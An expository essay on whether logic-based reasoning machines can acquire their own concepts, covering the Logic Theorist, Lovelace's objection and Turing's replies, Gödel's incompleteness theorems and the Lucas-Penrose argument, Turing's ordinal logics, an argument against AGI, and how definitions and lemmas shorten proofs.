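# Formal logic, machine intelligence and the origin of a machine's concepts

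## What do the logic and the concepts each contribute to a reasoning machine?

A formal logic is a system for deriving statements from other statements by their form, regardless of what they are about. Philosophers have studied such systems since Aristotle, and from the mid-1950s researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) used them to write programs that reason. A reasoning program of this kind needs a logic, which fixes the steps it may take, and concepts, which are ways of grouping or relating things, such as "mother" or "prime number", that it can reuse in further reasoning. In the early programs, people chose the concepts and the machine derived statements using them. There is an old dispute about whether a machine's concepts must come from people. The answer determines whether a machine built on logic can reason open-endedly or only within the concepts its designers supplied.

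### A small knowledge base

The vocabulary of a formal system is the set of names for objects, properties and relations that its statements may use. In UMBC's *First-Order Logic*, a set of university lecture notes, the user provides the symbols for individuals, functions and relations, while the logic provides variables, connectives such as "and" and "if", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". A primitive is an item of vocabulary that the system does not define from other items.

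A simple example uses a vocabulary of six primitives: the names Ruth, Tom and Ivy, and the relations "mother", "father" and "grandmother". An axiom is a statement that the designer enters as true, and a knowledge base is a set of axioms. The knowledge base in this example has two facts and a rule.

1. mother(Ruth, Tom), which the designer reads as "Ruth is the mother of Tom".
2. father(Tom, Ivy).
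3. For all x, y and z: if mother(x, y) and father(y, z), then grandmother(x, z).

An inference rule permits a new statement whenever statements of a certain shape are already on the page. Three such rules are enough here. Instantiation puts names in place of the variables in a "for all" statement. Conjunction joins two statements with "and". Detachment, which logicians also call modus ponens, passes from "if A then B" together with A to B alone. A derivation is a list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an inference rule, so the list continues:

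4. If mother(Ruth, Tom) and father(Tom, Ivy), then grandmother(Ruth, Ivy). (From 3 by instantiation, with Ruth for x, Tom for y and Ivy for z.)
5. mother(Ruth, Tom) and father(Tom, Ivy). (From 1 and 2 by conjunction.)
6. grandmother(Ruth, Ivy). (From 4 and 5 by detachment.)

We can now replace every word in the vocabulary with an arbitrary letter, using a, b and c for the three people and R, S and T for the three relations.

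1. R(a, b).
2. S(b, c).
3. For all x, y and z: if R(x, y) and S(y, z), then T(x, z).
4. If R(a, b) and S(b, c), then T(a, c).
5. R(a, b) and S(b, c).
6. T(a, c).

Every line has the same justification as before, because the inference rules depend only on a statement's form and on where the same symbol recurs. The reasoning therefore still holds without any reference to the family.

Logicians specify what the letters are about separately, with an interpretation. For a language like this one, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and, as *Predicate Calculus* explains, specifies which objects stand in the relation each relation symbol represents. The designer has a family in mind, but a, b and c could also be the numbers 12, 6 and 2, with R read as "is twice", S as "is three times" and T as "is six times". All three axioms are true on this reading too, and so is the conclusion, since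 12 is six times 2.

An interpretation that makes all the axioms true is a model of the knowledge base, and a statement is a logical consequence of the axioms if it is true in every model. The designer can rely on line 6 because the family is one of these models, provided the designer entered no false axioms. In *Propositions*, part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on AI (2023), the designer first chooses a world to represent, then chooses symbols and gives them meanings, and only then enters axioms. The axioms are the first thing the machine receives, so the designer has chosen the concepts before the machine has any input.

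In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed renaming as a test, in a paper quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*. Programs of the time recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol HAPPINESS to a symbol STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advised programmers to replace such names in key places with machine-generated labels such as G1073 and see whether they still admired the system. Often, readers had been supplying a meaning from the English word that the program itself didn't contain.

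Axioms restrict what the symbols can stand for, and more axioms restrict it further, so renaming the symbols does not show that they are empty. For example, the arithmetical reading fails if we add the statement that nobody is both a mother and a father, because 12 is twice 6 and also three times 4. Some unintended readings remain possible however many axioms are added, because one can always replace each person with a different number and carry the relations across. But the axioms do fix a pattern of relations, which the designer supplied along with the words.

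### Two senses of "open-ended"

A reasoning system can draw an unlimited number of conclusions from a fixed vocabulary. The family example has three relations and three names, which allow 27 basic statements, and only three of these follow from the axioms. But if the designer adds a function symbol for "the mother of" and an axiom that, for every x, the mother of x stands in the relation "mother" to x, the system can derive a statement about the mother of Ivy, another about the mother of the mother of Ivy, and so on forever. John Licato and Selmer Bringsjord (2011), in *In Defense of the Neo-Piagetian Approach*, discuss the same property in human thought, where it is called productivity. Anyone who can think of two concepts can combine them with "and", "or" and "not" in a practically unlimited number of ways.

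They list learning new concepts as a separate requirement for a system with human-level cognition, and the family example doesn't meet it. Anyone told that Ruth is Tom's mother can infer that Ruth is older than Tom. The system can't derive this from its knowledge base because its vocabulary has no symbol related to age. Something has to introduce "older" and connect it to "mother". The vocabulary also lacks "parent", but this is a milder problem because the system can already express "mother or father", and the new word would only abbreviate that.

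Open-ended reasoning in the stronger sense can keep extending its own vocabulary and questions, as well as its conclusions. It is easy to confuse with the weaker sense, in which only the conclusions keep growing, because a machine that never stops producing theorems looks inexhaustible. Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern what a system of axioms can prove in its existing vocabulary, and do not directly address where a vocabulary comes from.

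### What a designer can supply

The inference rules usually come with the logic. Beyond them, a designer can supply up to four things:

1. The vocabulary, which settles what the system can state.
2. The axioms, which settle what follows.
3. The guidance of the search, which settles which of the permitted steps the system tries, and in what order.
4. The standard of what is worth finding, which settles what counts as a result.

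Guidance matters because logic permits many valid steps that are useless. From "Ruth is the mother of Tom" a machine can derive "Ruth is the mother of Tom and Ruth is the mother of Tom", then a version with three copies, and so on, without ever making a mistake or getting anywhere. Alan Turing (1950), in his paper on whether machines can think, pointed out that a logical system permits a very large number of steps at every stage. The choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", although both reason soundly.

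A reasoning machine needs a standard of relevance for a related reason. Pertti Saariluoma and Antero Karvonen (2023), in *Theory languages in designing artificial intelligence*, argue that a formal language provides no way to decide what is relevant. One can divide any collection of objects in many ways, and nothing in the language makes one division better than another. Their argument is persuasive about a formal language alone, but a program may well also contain a formula for scoring divisions, or theorems, as more or less interesting. If it does, we need to ask who wrote that formula.

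### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It was the first working example of the effort to build intelligence on logic, and some regard it as the first AI program. It was designed to prove theorems from chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In the experiments that Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957, it proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems.

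These theorems belong to propositional logic, which deals with whole statements, written p, q and r, and the ways of combining them. The program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. It used substitution to try to turn an axiom or an earlier theorem into the target by replacing variables. It used detachment to look for a known result of the form "p implies the target", and then took p as a new problem. It used chaining to try to prove "p implies r" through a statement q, where p implies q and q implies r.

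The proof of theorem 2.01 in *Principia* needs only an axiom, a substitution and a definition. The theorem states that if p implies not-p, then not-p. The axiom is "(p or p) implies p", and replacing p with not-p throughout gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

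*Executable Archaeology* (David Moews and Jeff Shrager, 2026) describes what is probably the first machine run of the 1956 version. In 1956, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out its steps by hand. Moews repaired the published code, in which one routine could loop forever by replacing a variable with an expression containing that variable. The repaired program proved 40 of the 52 theorems, so the famous score holds up well even for this version.

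People supplied all four items on the list. The vocabulary, with "or" and "not" as primitives and "implies" defined from them, came from Whitehead and Russell, as did the five axioms. Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied the guidance, which consisted of the methods and limits on how much effort the program could spend on a problem. The standard of what was worth finding came from *Principia*, since the program received each of the book's theorems as a target and never had to propose one. Its growing stock of earlier results also came from the book. Moews and Shrager note that in both the 1957 experiments and the rerun, the program could use every preceding theorem whether or not it had proved it.

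Both the 1956 and 1957 versions of the Logic Theorist failed to prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", and Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could not possibly prove it. Whitehead and Russell had proved it from the same axioms in the same vocabulary, so the fault was in the program's methods, and a designer could fix them without giving the machine any new concept.

For theorem 2.85, later in the same chapter, the Logic Theorist found a shorter and more direct proof than the one in *Principia*. Simon showed it to Russell, who "responded with delight". The book already contained the theorem and every symbol in it, so the program contributed only the new proof. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, soon proposed to put everyday common sense into logical form as well, which would require a far larger vocabulary and far more axioms.

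### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of the view that machines add nothing of their own in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), more than a century before the Logic Theorist. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed to be controlled by punched cards, and she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, though it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate any truths, and its role was to make available what people already knew.

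Lovelace thought the engine could reach conclusions without limit. In an earlier note she observed that a few fundamental relations lead to combinations "unlimited in variety and extent" if one carries the deductions far enough. Her main worked example is a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, an infinite sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of mathematics, each from the ones before it. She even thought the engine might compose elaborate music, if somebody first put the relations between pitched sounds into a form it could operate on. Her denial that the engine could originate anything therefore applies most strongly to the terms in which it reaches its conclusions.

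Turing answered Lovelace in several ways, which address different points. He agreed that the machines she knew about gave her no reason to credit them with originality. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too. The limits of digital machines therefore cannot be inferred from what one machine had been seen to do, but whether any of them can originate something remains open.

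Turing answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by saying that no one can be certain of doing better, since a person's original work may have grown out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, saying that machines surprised him all the time. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they assume that anyone who has a fact immediately has all its consequences. That assumption is false, so working out the consequences has real merit.

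The reply about surprise is correct, and the new proof of theorem 2.85 supports it. But the reply concerns a machine's conclusions, so someone can accept it and still doubt that a machine can extend its own vocabulary. Turing came closer to addressing that doubt when he compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance multiplies. He suggested that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one idea on average, but a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

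Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. One version would have a complete system of logical inference built in, with a store of definitions and propositions. It would also have instructions about which steps to take. Some would be "given by authority", and the machine would produce others itself by generalising from experience. Turing was more cautious about concepts. One of his sample instructions forbids the machine to use a class unless it falls within a class that the teacher has mentioned. He meant this to prevent certain logical fallacies, but a machine that obeyed it could only subdivide the classes its teacher had mentioned.

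## Do the limiting theorems of logic put general intelligence out of reach?

The Logic Theorist failed on theorem 2.13 because its search methods were too weak, and better methods would have found the proof. The logician Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that a search can also fail because no proof exists. Any consistent system of a very general kind has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Some philosophers and scientists have concluded from this that no machine can match a human mind.

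### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its vocabulary, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, covers every theory that meets three conditions:

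1. The theory is consistent.
2. A mechanical procedure can list its axioms.
3. It contains enough arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are sufficient. Logicians call them Robinson arithmetic.

Every such theory is incomplete. The family knowledge base is also incomplete, since it neither proves nor disproves that Ivy is Tom's mother, but its designer can settle that question by adding an axiom. Adding axioms this way can't complete a theory that meets Gödel's conditions, because every consistent extension with listable axioms is also incomplete. Some useful theories don't meet the third condition and are complete, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication and elementary Euclidean geometry.

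Gödel's proof constructs a statement that the theory cannot settle. The family example showed that one can read statements about people as statements about numbers, and Gödel did the same with statements about proofs. For a theory F, the construction goes as follows:

1. Give every formula of F, and every proof in F, its own number. Any code will do, provided that a machine can translate in both directions.
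2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the number of a proof of formula number y" corresponds to a relation between numbers that F can express in its arithmetical vocabulary. For any two particular numbers, F correctly proves that the relation holds or that it does not.
3. Some formulas have a blank for a number, as in "_ is even". Write a formula B that is true of a number n exactly when F has no proof of formula number n with n itself in the blank.
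4. B has a number too. Call it b, and put b in B's blank. The result is the Gödel sentence, G. By step 3, G is true exactly when F has no proof of formula number b with b in the blank. But that sentence is G itself, so G is true exactly when F has no proof of G. F can prove this equivalence.

Suppose that F proved G. The proof would have a number, so F could also prove that a proof of G exists. But F proves that G holds only if no such proof exists, so F would contradict itself. If F is consistent, then, it has no proof of G, so G is true.

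F does not prove the negation of G either, if we assume slightly more than consistency. The extra assumption is that F never proves that some number has a checkable property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. Rosser constructed a slightly different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of this kind, with a little more arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. F can express its consistency as the statement that no number encodes a proof of "0 = 1". The argument that a consistent F has no proof of G can also be carried out within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

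A consistency proof from outside F remains possible. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic does not prove.

### Undecidability and the search for proofs

The family example uses first-order logic, which has names, relations and quantifiers that range over objects. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it is a truth of logic.

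One proof that logic is undecidable starts from Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms. We can join them with "and" into a single sentence A. A statement B then follows from the axioms exactly when "if A then B" is a truth of logic. A procedure that could always tell whether a statement is a truth of logic could therefore always tell whether a statement is a theorem of Robinson arithmetic. Gödel's methods show that no procedure can do that.

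A program can still find a proof whenever one exists, given unlimited time, by generating every possible derivation in order of length. But if a statement does not follow, the search may never end. Suppose we ask the family knowledge base, with its extra function symbol for "the mother of", whether Ivy is Ruth's grandmother. A simple program will derive statements about ever more remote mothers and never reach an answer. A person can see that it will never reach one, and a better program could too, but no program can detect every such case.

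The same limit applies to equations that a schoolchild can read. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four solutions in integers, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Equations of this type are called Diophantine equations. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that there is no general method for deciding whether a given Diophantine equation has a solution in integers.

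Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but programs can still solve particular problems, and AI systems have now proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. In practice, a program searching for a proof must sometimes give up without knowing whether a longer search would have succeeded, and so must a person.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem does separate people from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Lucas's version has four steps:

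1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. A machine that could match a human mind would be consistent and able to do arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, it could not produce the Gödel sentence of its own system.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

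Lucas supported step 1 by pointing out that a machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. This is correct for a machine that only proves theorems. Sieg (2020) explains in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Gödel thought his theorems took their most satisfactory form when Turing's idealised computing machines defined what counts as a formal theory.

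But a machine might also adopt unproved statements as axioms and withdraw them if they lead to a contradiction, as the logician Hartley Rogers suggested. Lucas replied that such a machine would still follow rules, so it would have a Gödel sentence too. This does not follow, because Gödel's theorem requires axioms that a procedure can list, and in general no procedure can list the statements that such a machine will never withdraw.

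Step 2 assumes that the machine is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument does not apply to it. Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". He said that we correct them when we notice them, and that we are not willing to assert just anything.

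In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Jason Megill describes two objections to this answer. A contradiction might lie so deep in our beliefs that we never use it, or we might reason by a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed to be common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. So it is plausible that human reasoning is consistent, but nobody has established it.

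Step 3 is the weakest. Gödel's theorem shows only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional as well as any person can. To conclude that the sentence itself is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This reply goes back to Putnam in 1960, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is now wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

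We have grounds for believing that a familiar theory such as Peano arithmetic is consistent, including Gentzen's proof. But a designer can also give a machine the principle Gentzen used. To refute the claim that the mind is a machine, Lucas needs to recognise the consistency of a system that produces all the mathematics a human being could produce, and he gives no method for doing this. He says that we must assume our own consistency "if thought is to be possible at all", and that we can resolve to remove any contradiction that appears. But assuming that we are consistent does not make us so, and a machine could make the same assumption.

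In his 1994 version, Penrose tries to supply the missing knowledge. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So I know that F is sound, and that it remains sound if we add the statement that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system, which is supposed to capture my reasoning, cannot prove this sentence, so the supposition that F captures all my mathematical reasoning must be false.

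The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the claim that I know my own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction. Drew McDermott, who proposed the renaming test for AI programs, objects to it on historical grounds. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument needs only the truths they regard as unassailable. This would help if mathematicians could reliably tell which truths those are, but McDermott finds Penrose's account of them too vague to show how.

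Step 4 extends the argument from one machine to all of them. Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to beat them all at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine as a model of the mind and he then finds something it cannot do.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) points out that the opponent is also human, so winning every round would show only that Lucas can defeat the machines that a person can specify. Lucas also needs to see the machine's program, because he cannot construct its Gödel sentence just by watching its output. Lucas later said that other mathematicians and computers could help him with a very complicated machine. Even with their help in constructing the sentence, he would still need to know that the machine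 was consistent.

Benacerraf then works out what does follow from Gödel's theorems. Take any machine M, and assume that I can prove only truths. The following claims cannot all be true:

- I can prove that M's output includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything M proves is something I can prove.
- M can prove everything that follows logically from what I can prove.

If I could show that M proves only what I can prove, I could infer that M is consistent. M could then also prove its own consistency, since it proves everything that follows from what I can prove. By the second incompleteness theorem, M would be inconsistent. Benacerraf concludes that I may well be a Turing machine, but that if I am, perhaps I cannot find out which one.

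Gödel was also more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but because of a philosophical conviction that human reason does not ask questions it can never answer. As Koellner emphasises, Gödel did not argue that the incompleteness theorems show the mind cannot be mechanised. Krajewski (2020) observes that logicians have argued ever since that the theorems alone do not imply this.

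### Adding axioms forever

Adding a theory's Gödel sentence as a new axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has a Gödel sentence of its own. A program can keep adding these sentences automatically. Lucas considers a machine with such a "Goedelizing operator" and correctly replies that Gödel's theorem still applies to it. Even after infinitely many additions, a finite rule generates all the new axioms, so a procedure can list them and the theorem applies to the whole collection.

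In 1939 Turing studied how far the process can go. He started with a theory T₀ and added the axiom that T₀ is consistent, which gives T₁. Adding the consistency of T₁ gives T₂, and so on. The theory T-omega combines all the finite stages, and adding its consistency as an axiom gives stage omega-plus-one. The process can continue from there.

Turing proved that if a machine can check whether any given number has property P, and every number does have it, then one of these sequences proves "every number has property P" by stage omega-plus-one. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that if each stage adds a stronger axiom (roughly, that everything the previous theory proves is true), such sequences can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

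These results seem to overcome incompleteness, but Turing's proof relies on a trick. To state that T-omega is consistent, we must describe its axioms through a program that lists the earlier stages, and many programs list the same stages. Turing chose one that also checks P for 0, 1, 2 and so on. As long as every number passes, the program lists the ordinary stages. If a number fails, the program inserts a stage whose axioms include the statement that the combined theory is consistent. The combined theory would then prove its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

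Even T₀ can prove this fact about the program. It can therefore prove that if the combined theory is consistent, every number has P. The next stage adds the axiom that the combined theory is consistent, so it proves that every number has P.

But the program lists the intended stages only if every number has P, so anyone using the sequence to learn whether every number has P would need to know the answer before choosing the program. No mechanical procedure can pick out all and only the programs that describe genuine sequences. A machine can therefore go on adding axioms forever, but it cannot learn from these results which ones to add.

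Mathematicians have to make such choices too. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether the projective sets, a certain family of sets of real numbers, all have a well-defined size. Axioms asserting that there are extremely large infinite numbers called Woodin cardinals do settle it, and many set theorists find these axioms plausible. A stronger theory can also shorten the proofs of old theorems, which is another reason to adopt one. The existing vocabulary of set theory is enough to define a Woodin cardinal, but somebody had to form the concept before anyone could propose the axioms.

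### An argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith offer a separate impossibility argument that does not depend on incompleteness. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or copes about as well as people do with the problems around them. The argument of Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), runs roughly as follows:

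1. The only way to build an AGI is to create a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. No one can build such a model for a complex system, and the human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
4. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think that even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that mathematicians cannot use those laws to predict a system so complex. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simpler examples of such a system. They say that predicting these systems would require mathematical discoveries even more far-reaching than the calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such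 advance is possible.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems well enough with the claim that no method could ever exist. Establishing the second claim takes a proof like Turing's for the halting problem. He proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, by showing that a program that could do this would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith mention the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but they give no comparable proof. Their evidence concerns known methods, and neither it nor the opinions of two great physicists rules out unknown ones.

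Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of anything. People drive cars and hold conversations with only partial knowledge of a complex world, and a machine could do the same. Most AI researchers aim to produce intelligent behaviour, which need not involve copying how a brain produces it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to saying that one can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

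This objection applies to the claim that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes and reject them. But language models can now converse on a vast range of subjects, and their developers did not need a predictive model of the brain to build them. The models' success shows that machines can acquire some very general abilities by another route, though it does not prove that they can acquire every human ability.

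### What the theorems leave open

Gödel's theorems apply to a fixed theory F. Neither a mathematician nor a machine can prove F's Gödel sentence by reasoning strictly from F's axioms, but both can move to a stronger theory. The Gödel sentence is a statement about ordinary arithmetic in F's own vocabulary, so F can express it without any new concept but lacks an axiom from which to prove it.

A related theorem by Alfred Tarski does concern the limits of a vocabulary. It implies that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. The vocabulary of arithmetic therefore cannot define the concept of arithmetical truth, although a richer language can. The theorem doesn't show how a person or a machine that started with only the vocabulary of arithmetic could acquire that concept.

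## Can a new definition add anything to a logical system?

The vocabulary of arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth, but an existing vocabulary is often enough to define a new word. In the family knowledge base, "parent" is an example. An explicit definition gives a condition, in the old vocabulary, that holds exactly when the new word applies:

For all x and y: parent(x, y) if and only if mother(x, y) or father(x, y).

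With this definition, the system can derive new statements that contain "parent", such as parent(Ruth, Tom), but nothing new about mothers, fathers or grandmothers.

### Replacing a word with its definition

If someone uses the definition to derive a statement C that does not contain "parent", we can replace every expression of the form parent(s, t) in the derivation with "mother(s, t) or father(s, t)".

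1. The old axioms stay the same, because they do not contain "parent".
2. The definition now has the same condition on both sides of "if and only if". It is a truth of logic, so the system can prove it without any axiom.
3. Every inference is still correct, because the rules depend only on form and we made the same replacement everywhere.
4. C stays the same.

The result is a derivation of C from the old axioms alone. For example, one might argue that Ruth is Tom's mother, so Ruth is Tom's parent, so someone is Tom's mother or father. After the replacement, the middle step is "Ruth is Tom's mother or father", and the argument is still valid.

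The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives two traditional requirements for a definition. First, adding it must produce a conservative extension of the old theory, meaning an enlarged theory that proves no new statements in the old vocabulary. Second, the new word must be eliminable, meaning that every statement containing it is provably equivalent, in the enlarged theory, to one without it. The definition of "parent" meets both requirements. *Foundations* (2020) describes the ability to add definitions as fundamental to any proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

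A definition can add a conceptual resource to a logical system without adding any new claim. Before "parent" is defined, the vocabulary can state that Ruth is Tom's mother or father, but it has no single relation symbol for what "parent" expresses. The encyclopedia's entry contradicts Whitehead and Russell, who called the definitions in *Principia Mathematica* "typographical conveniences".

### Words that the old vocabulary cannot define

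The knowledge base also lacked the word "older". Suppose that the designer adds it with three axioms:

- Every mother is older than her child.
- If x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z.
- Nobody is older than themselves.

This extension is not conservative. It proves that nobody is their own mother, since such a person would be older than themselves, and the original knowledge base did not prove that.

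A test that Alessandro Padoa described in 1900 shows that "older" cannot be defined from the other words. The test is to find two models in which the old words apply to the same things but the new word does not. Models can include people the knowledge base does not name, so both can include Max, who is unrelated to the others. Ruth is 70, Tom is 45 and Ivy is 10 in both models, but Max is 90 in the first and 5 in the second. All the axioms are true in both models, and the family relations are identical. Any formula that mentions only those relations must therefore be true of the same pairs of people in both. But Max is older than Ruth only in the first model, so no such formula defines "older".

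Evert Beth proved in 1953 that the test never misses a case in first-order logic. If any two models of a theory that agree about the old vocabulary also agree about the new word, the theory implicitly defines the word. Beth's theorem states that the theory then also proves an explicit definition of it. The encyclopedia's entry has an example that we can restate as three conditions on a property G of numbers:

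- 0 has G exactly when 0 or 1 has G.
- 1 has G exactly when neither 0 nor 1 has G.
- No other number has G.

These conditions fix the meaning of G, although they look circular. If 1 had G, the second condition would imply that it did not, so 1 lacks G. The second condition also implies that 0 and 1 cannot both lack G, so 0 has it. "x has G" therefore means "x = 0". By Beth's theorem, if axioms in first-order logic completely fix a new concept in terms of the old ones, the old vocabulary can already define it. The theorem fails in second-order logic, which has quantifiers over properties as well as objects.

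A word can also meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. We can add "true" to the vocabulary of arithmetic, with an axiom for each old sentence, such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4". These axioms prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, but by Tarski's theorem "true" is not eliminable. If we also add axioms about how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts, and allow proofs by induction to use the word "true", the theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove itself. So a new concept can help settle old questions, but only with axioms that go beyond a definition.

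### Counting the clauses

Explicit definitions do make statements shorter. Many programs that reason with logic use rules, or clauses, whose conditions are joined only by "and". Rule 3 of the family knowledge base, which defines one kind of grandmother, has this form. Suppose we want such rules for the relation "ancestor exactly n generations back", starting from "mother" and "father".

Without "parent", each rule can cover only one sequence of mothers and fathers. Defining "grandparent" therefore takes four rules, for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. The number doubles with each generation, so a relation spanning n generations takes 2ⁿ rules. With "parent", three rules are enough for any n. Two define mothers and fathers as parents, and the third links n parents in a chain.

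*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) uses grandparents as an example to show why a program that learns rules might benefit from inventing a relation. The table also counts literals, which here are single uses of a relation, such as mother(x, y).

| Generations back | Rules without "parent" | Rules with "parent" | Literals without | Literals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
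| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 | 11,264 | 15 |

Much of this saving comes from the ban on "or" within a rule. Full first-order logic can describe ancestors ten generations back in one condition that uses "mother or father" ten times.

Definitions shorten statements more when they build on one another. We can define a grandparent as a parent's parent, an ancestor four generations back as a grandparent's grandparent, and so on. The tenth such definition reaches back 1,024 generations. Each time we replace the relations in it with their definitions, its length roughly doubles, until it mentions "parent" 1,024 times.

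But we can avoid even this growth. Suppose we have a condition for "k generations above" and want one for "2k generations above". The obvious condition for x to be 2k generations above z is that x is k generations above some y, and y is k generations above z. We can instead require that there is a y such that, for all u and v, if u is x and v is y, or u is y and v is z, then u is k generations above v. This version uses the shorter relation once instead of twice, so each doubling adds a fixed amount of text.

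Avigad (2001), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, proved that removing definitions from proofs in any classical first-order theory makes them at most polynomially longer, provided the theory proves that at least two things exist. This means that some fixed power of the original length limits the increase. In first-order logic, the most extreme reductions in proof length must therefore come from something other than explicit definitions. For propositional logic, *Encoding TLA+ set theory into many-sorted first-order logic* (2015) described efficient elimination of definitions as a major open question.

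### Lemmas and stronger theories

One way to shorten proofs is to use lemmas, which are statements that we prove once and then use repeatedly. Suppose that the number 1 has a property D, and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. Proving that 1,025 has D one number at a time takes 1,024 steps. But we can use the rule twice to prove a lemma, that D passes from any x to x + 2. Using that lemma twice proves a second, that D passes from any x to x + 4. Continuing this way, the tenth lemma shows that D passes from any x to x + 1,024, so we can use it once to prove that 1,025 has D.

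Gentzen proved in the 1930s that we can always remove the lemmas from a first-order proof, so they do not add any theorems either. But removing them can make proofs much longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems whose proofs grow modestly from one theorem to the next if they use lemmas. Without lemmas, the shortest proofs grow roughly like a tower of powers, 2, 2², 2^(2²), with one more 2 each time. The first four terms are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits.

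*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) explains a related result that Gödel announced in 1936. Second-order arithmetic can refer to sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic to sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems have a proof of some length L at one level, but their shortest proof at the level below is longer than g(L).

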